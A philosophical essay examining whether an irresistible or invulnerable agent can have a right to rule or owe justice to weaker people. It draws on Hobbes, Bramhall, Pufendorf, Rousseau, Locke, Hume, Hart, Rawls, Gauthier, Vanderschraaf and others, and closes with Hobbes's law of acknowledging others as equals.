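Bramhall thought that God could put himself under an obligation by making a promise, as he did to Abraham. Bramhall also said that God had the power to destroy Sodom while the righteous Lot was still in it, but could not do so consistently with his justice and the law he had laid down for himself. Hobbes replied that armies destroy the righteous along with the wicked all the time. About promises, he wrote that "he that can release himself when he will, is not obliged".

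Bramhall found this an odd thing for Hobbes to say. Hobbes saw necessity in everything, which seemed hard to reconcile with a God who could drop his decrees whenever he liked.

Hobbes is right about rules that people make for themselves. A man who resolves to get up at six can release himself from the resolution. But when he makes a promise to someone else, only the other person can release him. Hobbes agrees in chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, where he says that people get free of a covenant either by performing it or by being forgiven.

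Suppose the irresistible man promises a villager a tenth of the harvest for building a barn, and the villager builds it. The villager can forgive the debt. The irresistible man can refuse to pay, and nobody can make him, but refusing doesn't release him from the debt. He also lacks the excuse Hobbes usually allows in the state of nature, a reasonable suspicion that the other party will not perform, because the villager has already built the barn.

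By Hobbes's own rules, an irresistible man seems able to promise away some of his liberty, and he would act unjustly if he took it back. Until he makes a promise, nothing he does is unjust. He might still break his word, because Hobbes thought words too weak to restrain anyone who has nothing to fear.

### Weakness or gratitude

In a later book, *The Catching of the Leviathan*, Bramhall attacked the argument of *De Cive* 15.7 that people have to obey God because they are weak. He called it absurd and dishonourable to say that we obey God "because we cannot help it". He argued that we should obey out of gratitude, because we owe God our existence and preservation, and compared God to someone who plants a vineyard and may expect to eat its fruit.

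Hobbes replied that all power is honourable, and the greatest power most of all. He thought it nobler for a king to hold his kingdom by his own power than by the gratitude or gift of the people he has to punish.

If Bramhall is right about gratitude, God and the irresistible man are in quite different positions. God made the villagers and keeps them alive, while the irresistible man does neither, and if he eats their bread, he should be grateful to them. Hobbes can treat the two cases alike only because he ignores everything about God except his power.

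Hobbes's reply also counts against Byron's view that Hobbes had abandoned the argument from weakness by the time he wrote *Leviathan*. In the reply, Hobbes cites the passage from *De Cive* and says he had written "to the same sense" in *Leviathan*. But he now explains that he had been talking about the "necessity of our submission", which sounds less like a duty than a fact about what weak people are able to do.

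### Compelling people and obliging them

Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist of the next generation, thought Hobbes had confused force with the right to rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pufendorf's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he built on Hobbes, among other writers, and like him wanted above all to avoid destructive conflict. But in *Of the Law of Nature and Nations*, Pufendorf insists that the power to impose obligations comes "not from bare strength".

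Pufendorf argues that someone who has only force can make me decide to obey for a while, to avoid something worse. Once I stop being afraid, I have no reason to follow his judgement instead of my own. An obligation is supposed to give me a reason that outlasts the fear. A superior therefore needs some just ground for demanding obedience, such as my consent or the good he has done me, as well as the strength to punish me. Pufendorf thinks the strength is useful because people are apt to neglect even real obligations if nothing happens when they break them.

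A tenant might pay ten coins to his landlord or to an equally strong robber, whichever one comes to his door and demands them. If both fell asleep on the doorstep, he would still owe the landlord his rent but would owe the robber nothing. Liberty Fund's *Pufendorf and Universal Jurisprudence* quotes Pufendorf's definition of authority as an active moral power that someone exercises "legitimately and with a moral effect". The landlord's demand has a moral effect in that it bears on what the tenant ought to do, while the robber's bears only on what will happen to him.

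Hobbes can accept nearly all of this. When he says that the irresistible man rules by right, he means only that the man does no wrong by ruling. On Byron's reading of *Leviathan*, the others have no duty to obey him until they submit. So the irresistible man lacks authority in Pufendorf's sense, and Hobbes need not claim otherwise. Pufendorf's argument does count against *De Cive* 15.7, where Hobbes tries to derive an obligation from weakness alone.

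Pufendorf thinks the binding force of natural law comes solely from God's will, so he must explain why God's will binds anybody if strength can't. He would have to appeal to something other than God's strength, perhaps God's kindness to the people he made, and that would bring him close to Bramhall's argument from gratitude.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who wrote reflections on the dispute between Hobbes and Bramhall, thought that Hobbes and Pufendorf had made the same mistake. Both held that human beings are just by following laws that a superior has made. Since God has no superior, Hobbes had to explain God's justice differently, and he identified it with the power God exercises in handing out blessings and afflictions. Leibniz replied that justice is the will to hand these things out reasonably, not the power to hand them out. He called it goodness guided by wisdom and thought its rules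 were eternal and applied to God as much as to anyone.

Suppose there are two rulers whom nobody can resist. One feeds his villagers and judges their quarrels fairly, while the other tortures his to show how powerful he is. Since they have equal power and neither has promised anything, Hobbes must say that neither is unjust. Leibniz thought that a God like the second ruler would be a tyrant, and that people who believed in such a God might become very wicked themselves.

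Hobbes had tried to account for God's goodness by calling it part of God's power, namely the power to make himself worthy of love. Leibniz called this an evasion, because a ruler who intends no good to anyone has nothing in him to love. Leibniz also thought Hobbes was wrong to treat honour as a sign of power alone, since people also honour wisdom, goodness and justice.

Hobbes and Leibniz disagree partly about words, since Hobbes could agree that the torturer is cruel and only refuse to call him unjust. But they would still disagree if they settled on definitions. Hobbes uses "right" to mean a liberty, and someone has a liberty to do something only if he has no obligation not to do it. Leibniz thinks everyone has an obligation not to torture the innocent, even if nobody can punish them and they have never promised not to. If Leibniz is correct, the torturer doesn't have even the liberty that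 Hobbes says he has.

So this objection and Bramhall's claim that justice regulates power, unlike Pufendorf's objection, still apply when we read "right" as mere liberty. But both men assume that some rules of justice exist without anyone having made them, and in this dispute they appeal to such rules more than they prove them. They will probably not persuade someone who already accepts Hobbes's account, on which injustice is simply the breaking of a covenant.

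### A duty that lasts only as long as the force

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that a right of the strongest would be pointless even if it existed. In the central passage, which Crawford and Hucklesby quote in *Introduction*, he says that force is a physical power and that he does not see how it could have moral effects. People who yield to it act from necessity, or at best from prudence. They don't need a duty to obey while force makes them do so, and the supposed duty disappears once force no longer does.

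Rousseau imagines a robber surprising him at the edge of a wood. He has to hand over his purse, but he argues that if he could hide it, his conscience would not oblige him to give it up just because the robber's pistol is also a power.

The farmer from the previous section shows how little such a duty would add. His obligation under *De Cive* 15.7 ends exactly when obedience stops being in his interest, so if he knows the odds, being told that he is obliged teaches him nothing. If he had promised to obey, he would have some reason to do so even when resistance was likely to serve him better.

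A follower of Hobbes might answer that all obligation is prudence. Hobbes often writes this way, for instance when he calls the laws of nature dictates of reason about how to stay alive. If he is right, nobody has ever had the kind of duty Rousseau is asking for, so the irresistible man's inability to create it is no objection to his claim to rule.

But this answer would erase a distinction Hobbes needs. He says that a captive in chains may kill his master and escape, while a captive who has promised obedience in return for his life may not. If obligation were only prudence, and both captives had the same excellent chance of getting away with it, they would be equally free to try.

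A better reply for Hobbes is that Rousseau misdescribes the right. Hobbes holds that everyone has the right of nature from the start, whereas Rousseau assumes that force creates the right, so that it passes to whoever is strongest. If the irresistible man lost his strength through illness, he would still have the same liberty as anyone else, though he could do little with it. Rousseau's argument therefore fails against the liberty to rule, but it succeeds against the claim that weakness by itself obliges people to obey.

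Rousseau concludes that people owe obedience only to legitimate powers. Hobbes could agree, since he thinks subjects make a conqueror legitimate when they promise to obey him. But he would have to reject Rousseau's view that yielding to force is not an act of the will. Hobbes thinks a man who promises out of fear still chooses to promise, and is bound by it. An irresistible man who wanted more than bare liberty would therefore only have to frighten the others into promising to obey him.

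A promise to submit probably would not give an irresistible man everything Hobbes thinks it would. Bramhall tells of two Italian cities that disagreed about their border and asked the people of Rome to decide. The Romans gave each city a small piece of the land and kept the rest. The cities had to comply because they had agreed to accept the decision, but Bramhall says it was still plainly unjust. They had asked the Romans only to judge between them. If Bramhall is right, people who submit to an irresistible man may lose their right to resist him without making his treatment of them just.

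### Locke's foxes and lions

John Locke's objection would stand even if Hobbes were right about everything so far. In section 93 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke notes that the subjects of an absolute monarch have laws and judges to protect them from one another. If they ask what protects them from the monarch, his defenders tell them that the question is close to rebellion. Locke says it is as if people leaving the state of nature had agreed that all but one of them should live under laws. That one would keep his natural liberty, which would now be backed by much more power and "made licentious by impunity".

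Locke thinks people would agree to that only if they were so foolish that they took care to avoid harm from polecats and foxes but thought it safe to be eaten by lions.

A lion has no obligation to leave people alone and does them no injustice when it eats them, but it is still unwise to live with one. Locke has other arguments about what rulers may rightfully do, but his argument about the lion concerns which risks it is sensible to take, so it doesn't depend on what Hobbes means by "right".

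Hobbes replies that the weak gain protection. In the state of nature, they are in danger from many other people. Suppose that each of four neighbours has a 10 per cent chance every year of being killed by the others. A ruler whom none of them can resist stops the killing, but each year there is some chance that he will kill all four himself. Each of them is safer under him if that chance is below 10 per cent. Hobbes, who had watched his country fall into civil war, thought that people were far more often safer under such a ruler than without one.

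The comparison depends on how the ruler is likely to behave. An ordinary king can be hurt by his subjects, so fear of rebellion gives him some reason to treat them well, but a man whom all the others together could not hurt has no such fear. Hobbes's reply is therefore weakest when the ruler is irresistible, which is the case where he says that power gives a right to rule.

Locke says in section 137 that a person is much worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others than under the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men. Separate men get in one another's way, and their victim can hide from some of them and ally with others, which he can't do when they all obey one man.

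But Locke is advising people who have a choice. The man in *De Cive* 15.5 does not ask the others to make him their ruler, because he is already stronger than all of them together. They may then do best to submit. Locke's comparison of a ruler to a lion gives people a reason to keep anyone from gaining such power, if they still can, but no reason to fight someone who already has it.

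## The view that justice holds only among those who can threaten or help one another

Some philosophers think that people keep rules of justice with one another because each has something to fear or gain from the others. An invulnerable agent with nothing to gain from other people would have no part in this arrangement. Like a lion with its prey, it would break no duty of justice however it treated them, but it would also acquire no right to rule them.

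### Athens and Melos

In 416 BC the Athenians landed an army on Melos, a small island that had stayed out of their war with Sparta, and demanded that it submit. Thucydides presented the negotiations as a dialogue in his *History of the Peloponnesian War*, which Hobbes published in English translation in 1629, long before *Leviathan*.

The Athenian envoys refuse to discuss right and wrong. They do not claim that defeating the Persians made their rule lawful or that the Melians have injured them, and they tell the Melians not to plead innocence. They say both sides know that "justice is then only agreed on when the necessity is equal", and that otherwise the stronger side takes as much as it can and the weaker side accepts the best terms it can get.

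Unlike Hobbes's irresistible man, who rules by right, the Athenian envoys claim no right to Melos. Taken literally, their words only describe when people argue about justice, and that description could be accurate even if Athens was acting unjustly.

In an earlier speech in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Athenian speakers explain why their subjects complain so much. Athens could have used force, they say, but let its subjects go to law instead. The subjects came to expect equal treatment, so a small loss in court angered them more than open robbery would have. According to the speakers, people resent a wrong from an equal but accept force from someone stronger as a necessity. The speakers may be right that robbery would have drawn fewer complaints, but that gives no reason to think it would have been less unjust.

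The Melians answered the envoys in terms of advantage. They said that everyone benefits if people in danger can gain something by appealing to fairness. Athens would benefit most, they argued, because if it ever fell, its enemies would follow its example when they took revenge. The envoys were not persuaded. When Melos surrendered, the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

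The Melians argued that Athens should respect justice because it might one day fall and need the protection of justice itself. This was a good argument, and Athens lost the Peloponnesian War twelve years later. The same argument would not work against an invulnerable agent.

Hobbes did not endorse the envoys' general claim when he commented on the dialogue. He thought the people of Athens had probably ordered their generals to take the island by any means. In that case, the generals had no reason to debate whether to obey, only whether to take the island "by fair or foul means".

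### Hume's weak creatures

*Of Justice*, a section of the Scottish philosopher David Hume's second *Enquiry* (1751), gives a theory that would support the Athenians. By justice Hume means mainly the rules about property and promises, and he argues that they exist only because they are useful. He tests this by imagining circumstances in which the rules would be useless. If everything people wanted were as plentiful as air, nobody would divide it into yours and mine. If everyone cared about his neighbour as much as about himself, nobody would need a promise. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will keep them afloat, whoever owns it. A decent man who falls among ruffians may arm himself with anybody's sword.

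Hume imagines a rational species living among us, so weak in body and mind that they cannot resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoke them. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to give them "gentle usage", but that justice would not restrain us. They could own nothing that we wanted, and would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. He says we could not call this a society, because a society requires some degree of equality.

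Like Hobbes, Hume thinks the stronger party does no injustice by taking what it likes. But Hobbes calls this liberty a right to rule, while Hume calls the stronger party's will "lawless".

They differ more sharply over promises, which bind an invulnerable agent less on this view than on Hobbes's. By Hobbes's own rules, the irresistible man who promised a villager grain for building a barn still owed the grain once the barn was built. For Hume, the duty to keep promises is part of justice and no longer holds where justice is useless. If the villager can never make the man regret breaking his word, the man may be unkind to keep the grain, but he does not owe it.

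The view does leave the agent with duties of humanity, which rule out torturing or starving the villagers and so could matter a great deal to them. But suppose the agent wants their valley, so it moves them gently to another one, gives them better houses and feeds them well. It may then have done all that humanity requires. If the villagers had property rights against it, they could still complain that the valley was theirs.

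Hume says that justice exists because it is useful to the public, and secure possession would be extremely useful to the weak creatures. He can call justice toward them "totally useless" only by leaving them out of the public, which he does on the grounds that they are too unequal to us to form a society with us. That inequality may explain why the strong would never bother to set up rules protecting the weak, but it is a poor reason for not counting the benefit to the weak if benefit is what gives justice its merit.

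Hume's examples also raise doubts about who is in this position. He says animals are plainly in it relative to us. He then says Europeans were "tempted" to imagine themselves equally far above the native peoples of America, and threw off justice and even humanity in dealing with them. "Tempted" suggests that the Europeans were mistaken. The example also suggests a danger in the theory, since anyone who wants to rob his neighbours has a motive to overrate his superiority over them.

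His last example is women. In many nations, he says, men hold women in something like slavery, and men acting together are strong enough to keep them there. Yet women commonly manage to break up the men's alliance and share in their rights, because individual men want their company and affection. They could not win a fight, but they can still make men feel their resentment by withholding these. So justice lapses in Hume's sense only if the weak can neither hurt the strong nor withhold anything the strong want.

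Hume treats self-sufficiency separately. If each person could survive and reproduce entirely alone, he says, people would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. In his account, a family has rules of justice for itself, several families extend them when they unite, and separate societies extend them further when they begin to trade. By the same reasoning, the scope of the rules should shrink if one party stops needing the others.

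### Rough equality in Hart and Rawls

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart takes a more cautious view in a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), which michaelgheller reprints with cuts in *Laws and Morals, by H.L.A. Hart*. Hart lists plain facts about people that give anyone who wants to survive a reason to have certain rules. These include that people are vulnerable to attack, and that they are roughly equal, since nobody is powerful enough to dominate the others for more than a short time without help. Hart thinks this rough equality makes it obvious why people need a system of mutual forbearance and compromise, which he calls the base of legal and moral obligation.

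He stresses that these facts could change. Some animals have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own species, and if people were protected in the same way, one obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear.

In Hart's example, everyone grows a shell that makes them invulnerable to attack. If only one man does, the others still need a rule against killing one another, and they have an even greater need for one that binds him. But he no longer has the usual reason to accept such a rule, which is that it protects him from attack. Hart also argues that nobody could force rule-breakers to obey unless enough people cooperated voluntarily because they found the rules in their interest. A man who could subdue everybody by himself would not need their cooperation, so he could impose rules that suited only him.

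None of this makes it permissible for the man in the shell to kill. Hart says that one reason for the rule against killing would vanish, and he leaves room for other reasons.

John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, builds on both writers. He calls the conditions that make cooperation both possible and necessary the "circumstances of justice". They include moderate scarcity and comparable powers among people, so that no one can dominate the rest and others can unite to block anyone's plans. Rawls says that without such conditions there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be no occasion for physical courage if nobody faced injury.

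An invulnerable agent that could subdue everyone would not meet Rawls's condition about power. But Rawls also gives a shorter version, in which the circumstances of justice hold whenever people make conflicting claims to social advantages under moderate scarcity. If the agent and a farmer want the same field, they meet the shorter version but not the longer one. Rawls says he shortens the list for simplicity, so he probably did not mean to drop the condition, but he doesn't explain how much depends on it.

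The rest of his theory gives power very little weight. He asks what principles people would choose in an "original position", a hypothetical meeting at which nobody knows his own place in society, and he designs it so that the balance of power cannot affect the result. He also denies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice. His example is from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who used game theory to divide evenings between two musicians, Matthew and Luke, who disturb each other. Matthew, a trumpeter, prefers both playing at once to silence, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and on Braithwaite's analysis he gets 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

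Rawls changes the example by making Matthew a drummer who does not care whether Luke plays. Luke now has nothing to bargain with, so under the same analysis, Matthew may play whenever he likes. Rawls thinks something has clearly gone wrong. An invulnerable, self-sufficient agent would be in the drummer's position on every issue.

Rawls also says that people have natural duties not to injure others or cause unnecessary suffering, and to help someone in danger if they can do so without excessive risk or loss. They owe these duties to persons generally, whatever institutions they share and whether or not they have promised anything. The duties seem to cover the invulnerable agent, which could help people at hardly any risk. However, Rawls derives them from a choice by people who know that the circumstances of justice hold, and he says that first principles always hold "under the circumstances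 of justice". A strict reader could therefore say that he never considered an agent whose plans nobody can block. I expect his rejection of threat advantage to decide the case, since it would be odd if someone could escape a duty by becoming more threatening.

### Usefulness in place of threat

David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, relies on bargaining in just the way that Rawls refuses to. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tries to show that rational people would accept moral constraints even if they cared only about their own ends, because people who can be relied on to cooperate do better than people who try to exploit one another. But he thinks this holds only for beings whose physical and mental capacities are, as Wikipedia's *Morals by Agreement* puts it, "either roughly equal or mutually complementary", since otherwise they couldn't expect cooperation to benefit them all.

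On this view, justice might hold between a strong person and someone too weak to threaten them, if the weaker person can help by doing something the stronger one can't.

Suppose the ruler of an impregnable castle wants music and only the villagers can play. A willing performance is worth 5 to him and costs 2 in wages, so he gains 3 by hiring them. He could instead force them to play for nothing. If fear makes them play so badly that the performance is worth only 1, he does better to hire them. But if a forced performance is worth 4, he does better to force them, so their talent does not protect them.

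On this view, justice covers the weak only if they offer the strong a benefit that force could not secure as well. According to Peter Vallentyne, quoted in Van Schoelandt's *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (2022), Gauthier leaves out animals, children, severely disabled people and future generations because they offer others no benefit "beyond what the latter can obtain unilaterally". Horses, for example, are very useful, but their owners can get work from them without an agreement. Similarly, stolen grain is as useful to a ruler as grain he buys, though he may find it harder to get honest advice by force.

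Complementary abilities can provide some of the protection that threats provide among equals, even if one party is invulnerable. For example, musicians have a small power over an invulnerable ruler who likes music, because they can refuse to play well. This power protects only the musicians, and only as long as the ruler likes music.

Gauthier also restricts how people may treat each other before they bargain. *Right Constraints?* (Lehning 1990) quotes his rule, which forbids a person to make others worse off unless he would otherwise become worse off himself. Ordinary people in the state of nature could often use this exception, but an invulnerable agent rarely could, so the rule would restrict that agent more than anyone else. The rule would still allow the agent to let people starve, because Gauthier distinguishes making someone worse off from failing to make him better off.

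It is hard to find a reason for the invulnerable agent to accept a rule against robbery. Two farmers might accept it because neither would cooperate with a man who had just robbed him. An agent that needs nobody's cooperation would gain nothing by accepting the rule, and would lose the chance to rob people.

### Justice owed to persons as such

Many philosophers have rejected these theories because of the people they leave out, an objection known as the Vulnerability Objection. Here "the vulnerable" means people who cannot contribute to what others produce by cooperating, such as infants and some severely disabled people, rather than everyone who can be hurt. Eriksson (2022) points out in *Sharing with the vulnerable?* that the word can also cover people who are unable to threaten or inconvenience anyone. Everyone else fits this second description in relation to an invulnerable agent.

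Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, argued in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that we usually think justice matters most where power is most unequal. If a landlord evicts a helpless widow, her helplessness makes us more inclined to call the eviction unjust. A theory on which she loses her claim because she is helpless seems to describe something other than justice.

In 1990, the American philosopher Allen Buchanan contrasted two kinds of theory of justice. In one, people have claims of justice because of what they contribute. In the other, which he called subject-centred, they have at least some claims because of traits such as having needs or being able to reason, whether or not they are useful or dangerous to others. On a subject-centred theory, the villagers keep their claims when the agent becomes stronger.

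Buchanan also argued that who can contribute depends on how people choose to organise their cooperation. Eriksson gives the example of a person who cannot walk, who is much less disabled in a society with ramps than in one full of stairs. An agent that controlled the arrangements could organise production so that nobody else had anything to contribute, and then say that it owed them nothing for that reason.

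Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), objects that social contract theories treat the people who choose the rules as the same people the rules are for. A parent can bargain for rules that protect a child who can't bargain. Nussbaum thinks that disabled people and many animals have claims based on their dignity, and that these claims don't depend on rough equality of power.

Gauthier accepts that his theory leaves people out. In a passage that Van Schoelandt quotes, he challenges readers whose moral intuitions it offends to say why those intuitions should count "if morality is to fit within the domain of rational choice". That is a fair reply to someone who agrees that every duty must benefit the person who has it, but Barry, Buchanan and Nussbaum don't agree. They can accept that a selfish ruler acts rationally when he robs the villagers and still say that he treats them unjustly.

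Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, defends Hume differently. He reads the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* as explaining why people have moral feelings, and thinks that on this reading an obligation of humanity can be as strict as one of justice. A father who neglects his children is blamed as much as a man who doesn't pay his debts. Hume also says that a rich man has a moral obligation to share what he does not need with people in want, and in his day English parishes had a legal duty to support the destitute. The two obligations differ in what causes the feelings behind them. People feel for a hungry child directly, but they approve of repaying a rich lender only because they see the value of the general rule.

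If Sugden is right, the word "justice" makes very little difference to how people should treat a sick neighbour. Most people have humane feelings, and where one person lacks them, others can help. The villagers are worse off because their treatment depends on the feelings of one agent whom they cannot replace or overrule. Calling its duty "justice" wouldn't make the agent kinder, but it lets the critics say that the agent has taken something that belonged to the villagers, whereas a follower of Hume can say only that it has behaved badly.

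### Punishing those who neglect the weak

Vanderschraaf's *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011) tries to answer the objection without giving up mutual advantage. He thinks the critics assume a "Contribution Requirement", that only those who contribute may share in the benefits, and he argues that the theory can do without it. Self-interested people could maintain a system that also provides for those who contribute nothing, as long as they punish anyone who neglects them.

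He supports this with a game, which he developed further in his book *Strategic Justice* and which Eriksson describes in detail. In each round the players meet in pairs, and one of them, the provider, has a good that he can divide. If the other player is active, he can reject the provider's offer, which destroys the good for both of them. If he is inactive, he must take whatever he is given. The roles change at random from round to round.

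Nobody can stop a greedy provider from keeping everything when he meets an inactive player. But the others find out, and from then on he counts as guilty. Providers offer him nothing when he is in need, and active players reject even his generous offers when he is the provider. A player stays innocent by offering half to every innocent player he meets, active or not. Since everyone in the basic game is sometimes inactive, everyone does better if all follow this rule than if they share only with active players.

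Sugden illustrates the same idea with a sick fund of the kind that British workers once ran for themselves. Suppose that each month one of ten workers, chosen by chance, falls sick. The other nine each give him a sum that costs the giver 1 but is worth 2 to a man without wages. On average, each worker gains 0.9 a month, because he has a one-in-ten chance of receiving 18 and a nine-in-ten chance of paying 1.

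Suppose that one of the ten can never pay. Each of the others then receives only 16 when he falls sick, so his average gain drops to 0.7 (1.6 minus 0.9), which is still better than having no fund. A worker who refuses to pay for the disabled man saves 1, but he loses his good standing and would receive nothing if he fell sick the next month, an average loss of 1.6. As long as the fund is almost certain to continue, he should pay.

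Eriksson accepts that such a system could last once people had it, but asks why selfish people would choose it. If the nine workers excluded the disabled man, each would gain 0.8 instead of 0.7, because each would have one fewer person to support. They have reason to help people who are temporarily helpless, since any of them may be next, but this gives them no reason to help someone they know will never be able to contribute. She adds that the right system of punishment can sustain almost any behaviour among selfish people, so the fact that one such system protects the weak proves little.

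She also argues that Vanderschraaf is open to his own criticism of Gauthier, which was that Gauthier put moral rules into the starting point of a bargain that was supposed to produce them. Vanderschraaf has no selfish reason for dropping the Contribution Requirement, she says, so he must be relying on a moral one.

This seems right to me about what selfish people would choose. Still, Vanderschraaf's example is enough to refute the claim that mutual advantage could never protect the weak. Van Schoelandt separates that claim from two others, that such protection is not guaranteed and that it is unlikely. He admits that nobody can guarantee this protection, and says that defenders of the theory must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask.

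An invulnerable agent causes a different problem. Suppose an eleventh worker, who never falls sick and needs nothing from the others, joins the fund. He pays 1 every month and gets nothing back, so he gains by leaving. The others can declare him guilty, but their only penalty is refusing to help during sickness, which doesn't affect him.

Eriksson reports a result in Vanderschraaf's game that supports the same point. Suppose a player meets only inactive people whenever he is the provider. He still benefits from a rule of sharing equally with everyone if he is himself inactive more than about 29.29 per cent of the time. An agent whom no one can resist is in much the same position, since everyone it meets is in effect inactive. But it is never helpless, and so never inactive, which means it does better without the rule.

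Both punishments in the game deny the guilty player something without injuring him. So they could still restrain the ruler of the impregnable castle, who cannot be hurt but wants music. If he cheats one musician, the others can stop playing for him. These punishments fail against an agent that is self-sufficient or can take whatever others refuse to give.

Dropping the Contribution Requirement lets people include those who are too weak to contribute anything. Vanderschraaf even worries that this makes the theory too inclusive, since it might require people to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some nonhuman creatures. But it does not help with the invulnerable agent, because no one can force the agent to contribute. The villagers could go on punishing one another for neglecting the sick, but they would have no way to include the agent among those who must help.

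Sugden's account still leaves one way for the agent to come under an obligation. He thinks people come to see a rule as morally binding if everyone keeps it, everyone expects the others to keep it, and each person who keeps it wants the others to keep it too. Keeping it need not be in each person's interest. When someone breaks such a rule and does harm, his victims resent it and bystanders sympathise with them. Sugden thinks a sense of obligation consists of these reactions. Suppose an agent kept its promises while it was weak, kept them out of habit once it was invulnerable, and liked others to keep theirs. People would still expect it to pay for its barns, and would think it had wronged the builder if one day it did not. But if it regularly failed to pay, they would stop expecting payment, and on this account the obligation would disappear too.

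## The view that equality must be acknowledged whether or not it is a fact

Theories of mutual advantage make justice depend on what people can do to or for one another, so they leave out an agent too strong to need other people. One of Hobbes's laws of nature seems to avoid this problem. It requires people to treat one another as equals even if they are not, so an agent could not escape it just by proving it was stronger.

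### The ninth law of nature

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes gives as a law of nature "That every man acknowledge other for his Equall by Nature." He calls breaking this law pride. He argues that if nature has made people equal, they should acknowledge it. Even if nature has made them unequal, "such equalitie must be admitted", because they still think themselves equal and will make peace only on equal terms.

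Suppose a strong farmer would get 5 from peace on equal terms, 8 from a peace in which his neighbour served him, and only 2 from war. The neighbour refuses to be a servant, so the farmer can't have the 8 and should accept the 5. This holds even if the farmer is the better man, because the neighbour may refuse out of a high opinion of himself even if that opinion is false.

Hobbes argues against Aristotle, who thought that nature fits some people to command and others to serve. He replies that very few people are so foolish that they would not rather govern themselves, and that people who think themselves wise hardly ever win when they fight people who distrust their own wisdom. In "Hobbesian Equality", a chapter of S. A. Lloyd's edited volume *Hobbes Today* (2013), Kinch Hoekstra thinks Hobbes would have wanted people to drop Aristotle's doctrine even if it were true. People who believe in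 natural ranks usually give themselves a high one, and they fight anyone who gives them a low one.

The law covers rights and benefits as well as manners. Hobbes derives a tenth law from it, under which nobody making peace may keep a right that he would not let everyone else keep. Everyone needs to keep some rights, such as the rights to govern his own body and to use air, water and the roads. Hoekstra points out that in *The Elements of Law* Hobbes also expects people who acknowledge others as equals to give them equal benefits.

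### Why the law looks circular

In chapter 13 Hobbes derives the war of all against all from natural equality, and he then derives the laws of nature that would end the war. Strangely, one of those laws requires people to accept natural equality, the claim he started from. Even more strangely, he adds that the claim may be false.

The Brazilian philosopher José Marques discusses the puzzle in a Portuguese article, *Hobbes e a medida da desigualdade entre os homens* (2009). He considers the reply that chapter 13 states a fact and the ninth law requires people to recognise it. He rejects this reply because people in chapter 13 must already believe they are equal, or they would not distrust one another as they do.

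Marques's own solution is that chapter 13 describes the state of nature, while the ninth law is for people who already have a government. In the state of nature, someone who plans a little better than his neighbours gains almost nothing, because anyone may steal what he saves. Under a sovereign he can keep his savings and add to them every year, so a small difference in talent grows into a large difference in wealth. The proud man thinks he owes all of this to his talent. He forgets that his talent was nearly useless until everyone else agreed to keep the peace, and that he has the most to lose if they stop. Marques thinks the law requires him to say in public, and convincingly, that other people are his natural equals, which is a small thing to do in return for what he has gained.

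This explains well why rich subjects should be modest. But Hobbes says that people who think themselves equal will not "enter into conditions of Peace" except on equal terms, and his tenth law also applies when people enter into peace. So the ninth law must also apply before there is a government.

Hoekstra explains the puzzle differently. He shows that Hobbes repeatedly describes people as naturally unequal in strength, experience, reason and passion, the four parts of human nature that Hobbes lists. François Peleau, a young French correspondent, raised much the same objection in a 1656 letter to Hobbes.

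Everyone's power to kill does not make people equal either, since two men may each be able to kill the other even though one would win nine fights out of ten. The seventeenth-century writer James Tyrrell mocked the argument with the story of a pope who choked on a fly, saying that the two would have been equals if the fly had done it on purpose.

Because the weaker can kill the stronger, even the better fighter should want peace. If he has a 10 per cent chance of dying in each fight and fights once a day, his chance of surviving a week is 0.9^7, or about 48 per cent. He and his weaker neighbour both do better under a government, even if they are not equals. Hoekstra concludes that Hobbes's argument requires only that natural inequalities not be "overwhelming, widespread, and manifest".

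Hoekstra thinks Hobbes calls people equal partly because he is following his own rule that people should acknowledge each other as equals. In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes first observes that the weak can easily destroy the strong, then says that people "ought to admit amongst themselves equality", and only much later in the chapter says that they are equal. If this is the real order of the argument, the argument is not circular, because Hobbes starts from the vulnerability of the strong and concludes that they had better treat others as equals.

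Acknowledging something, in this sense, is different from knowing it. Hobbes uses the Latin verb *agnoscere*. In Roman law a man could "acknowledge" his natural son, but he could also acknowledge a boy who was not his son by adopting him, which gave the boy a status without implying that the man was his natural father. Hoekstra similarly suggests that telling someone "you are my equal" may be less a claim about the facts than an offer of peace.

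Lloyd treats the equality of chapter 13 as an assumption. In a passage from her *Morality in the Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes* (2009) that Hoekstra quotes, she says that Hobbes is considering people who have no obligation to obey anyone, so we have to suppose that they are roughly equal in the qualities that would let some dominate others. Otherwise natural rulers would emerge. This also removes the circle, because equality is then part of the definition of the state of nature rather than a finding that the ninth law repeats. On her reading, an invulnerable agent would be a case that Hobbes had left out, rather than proof that chapter 13 is wrong.

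### Equality of mind

Some readers think that equality of mind matters more to Hobbes than equality of strength. Marques notes that a weak man who kills a strong one, whether by ambush or by finding allies, uses his wits to do it. Marques also thinks that constant danger makes people equally prudent, because nobody in the state of nature can safely ignore anything that might keep him alive.

*A "Levelling fancy"*, a thesis on civic equality, argues that Hobbes relies mostly on mental equality when he discusses the laws of nature. It gives most weight to the eleventh law, equity, which requires a judge to deal equally with both parties. Judges must therefore take natural equality as their standard when they apply the civil law, whatever the subjects think of one another.

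An invulnerable agent need not be cleverer than anyone else. If Marques is right that danger teaches prudence, a man who grew up in an impregnable castle might even be less prudent than the villagers outside, who would then have good reason to prefer their own judgement to his. But when Hobbes made this point against Aristotle, he could add that people who thought themselves wise would probably lose if they fought the others. He could not say this of the man in the castle, because the villagers cannot defeat him.

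Equity would not make him anyone's equal either. He could judge fairly between two villagers, but that would treat them as equals of each other, not of him. Under Hobbes's seventeenth law, nobody is a fit judge in his own cause, so someone else would have to judge a villager's complaint against him. But the villagers would have no way to bring him before another judge.

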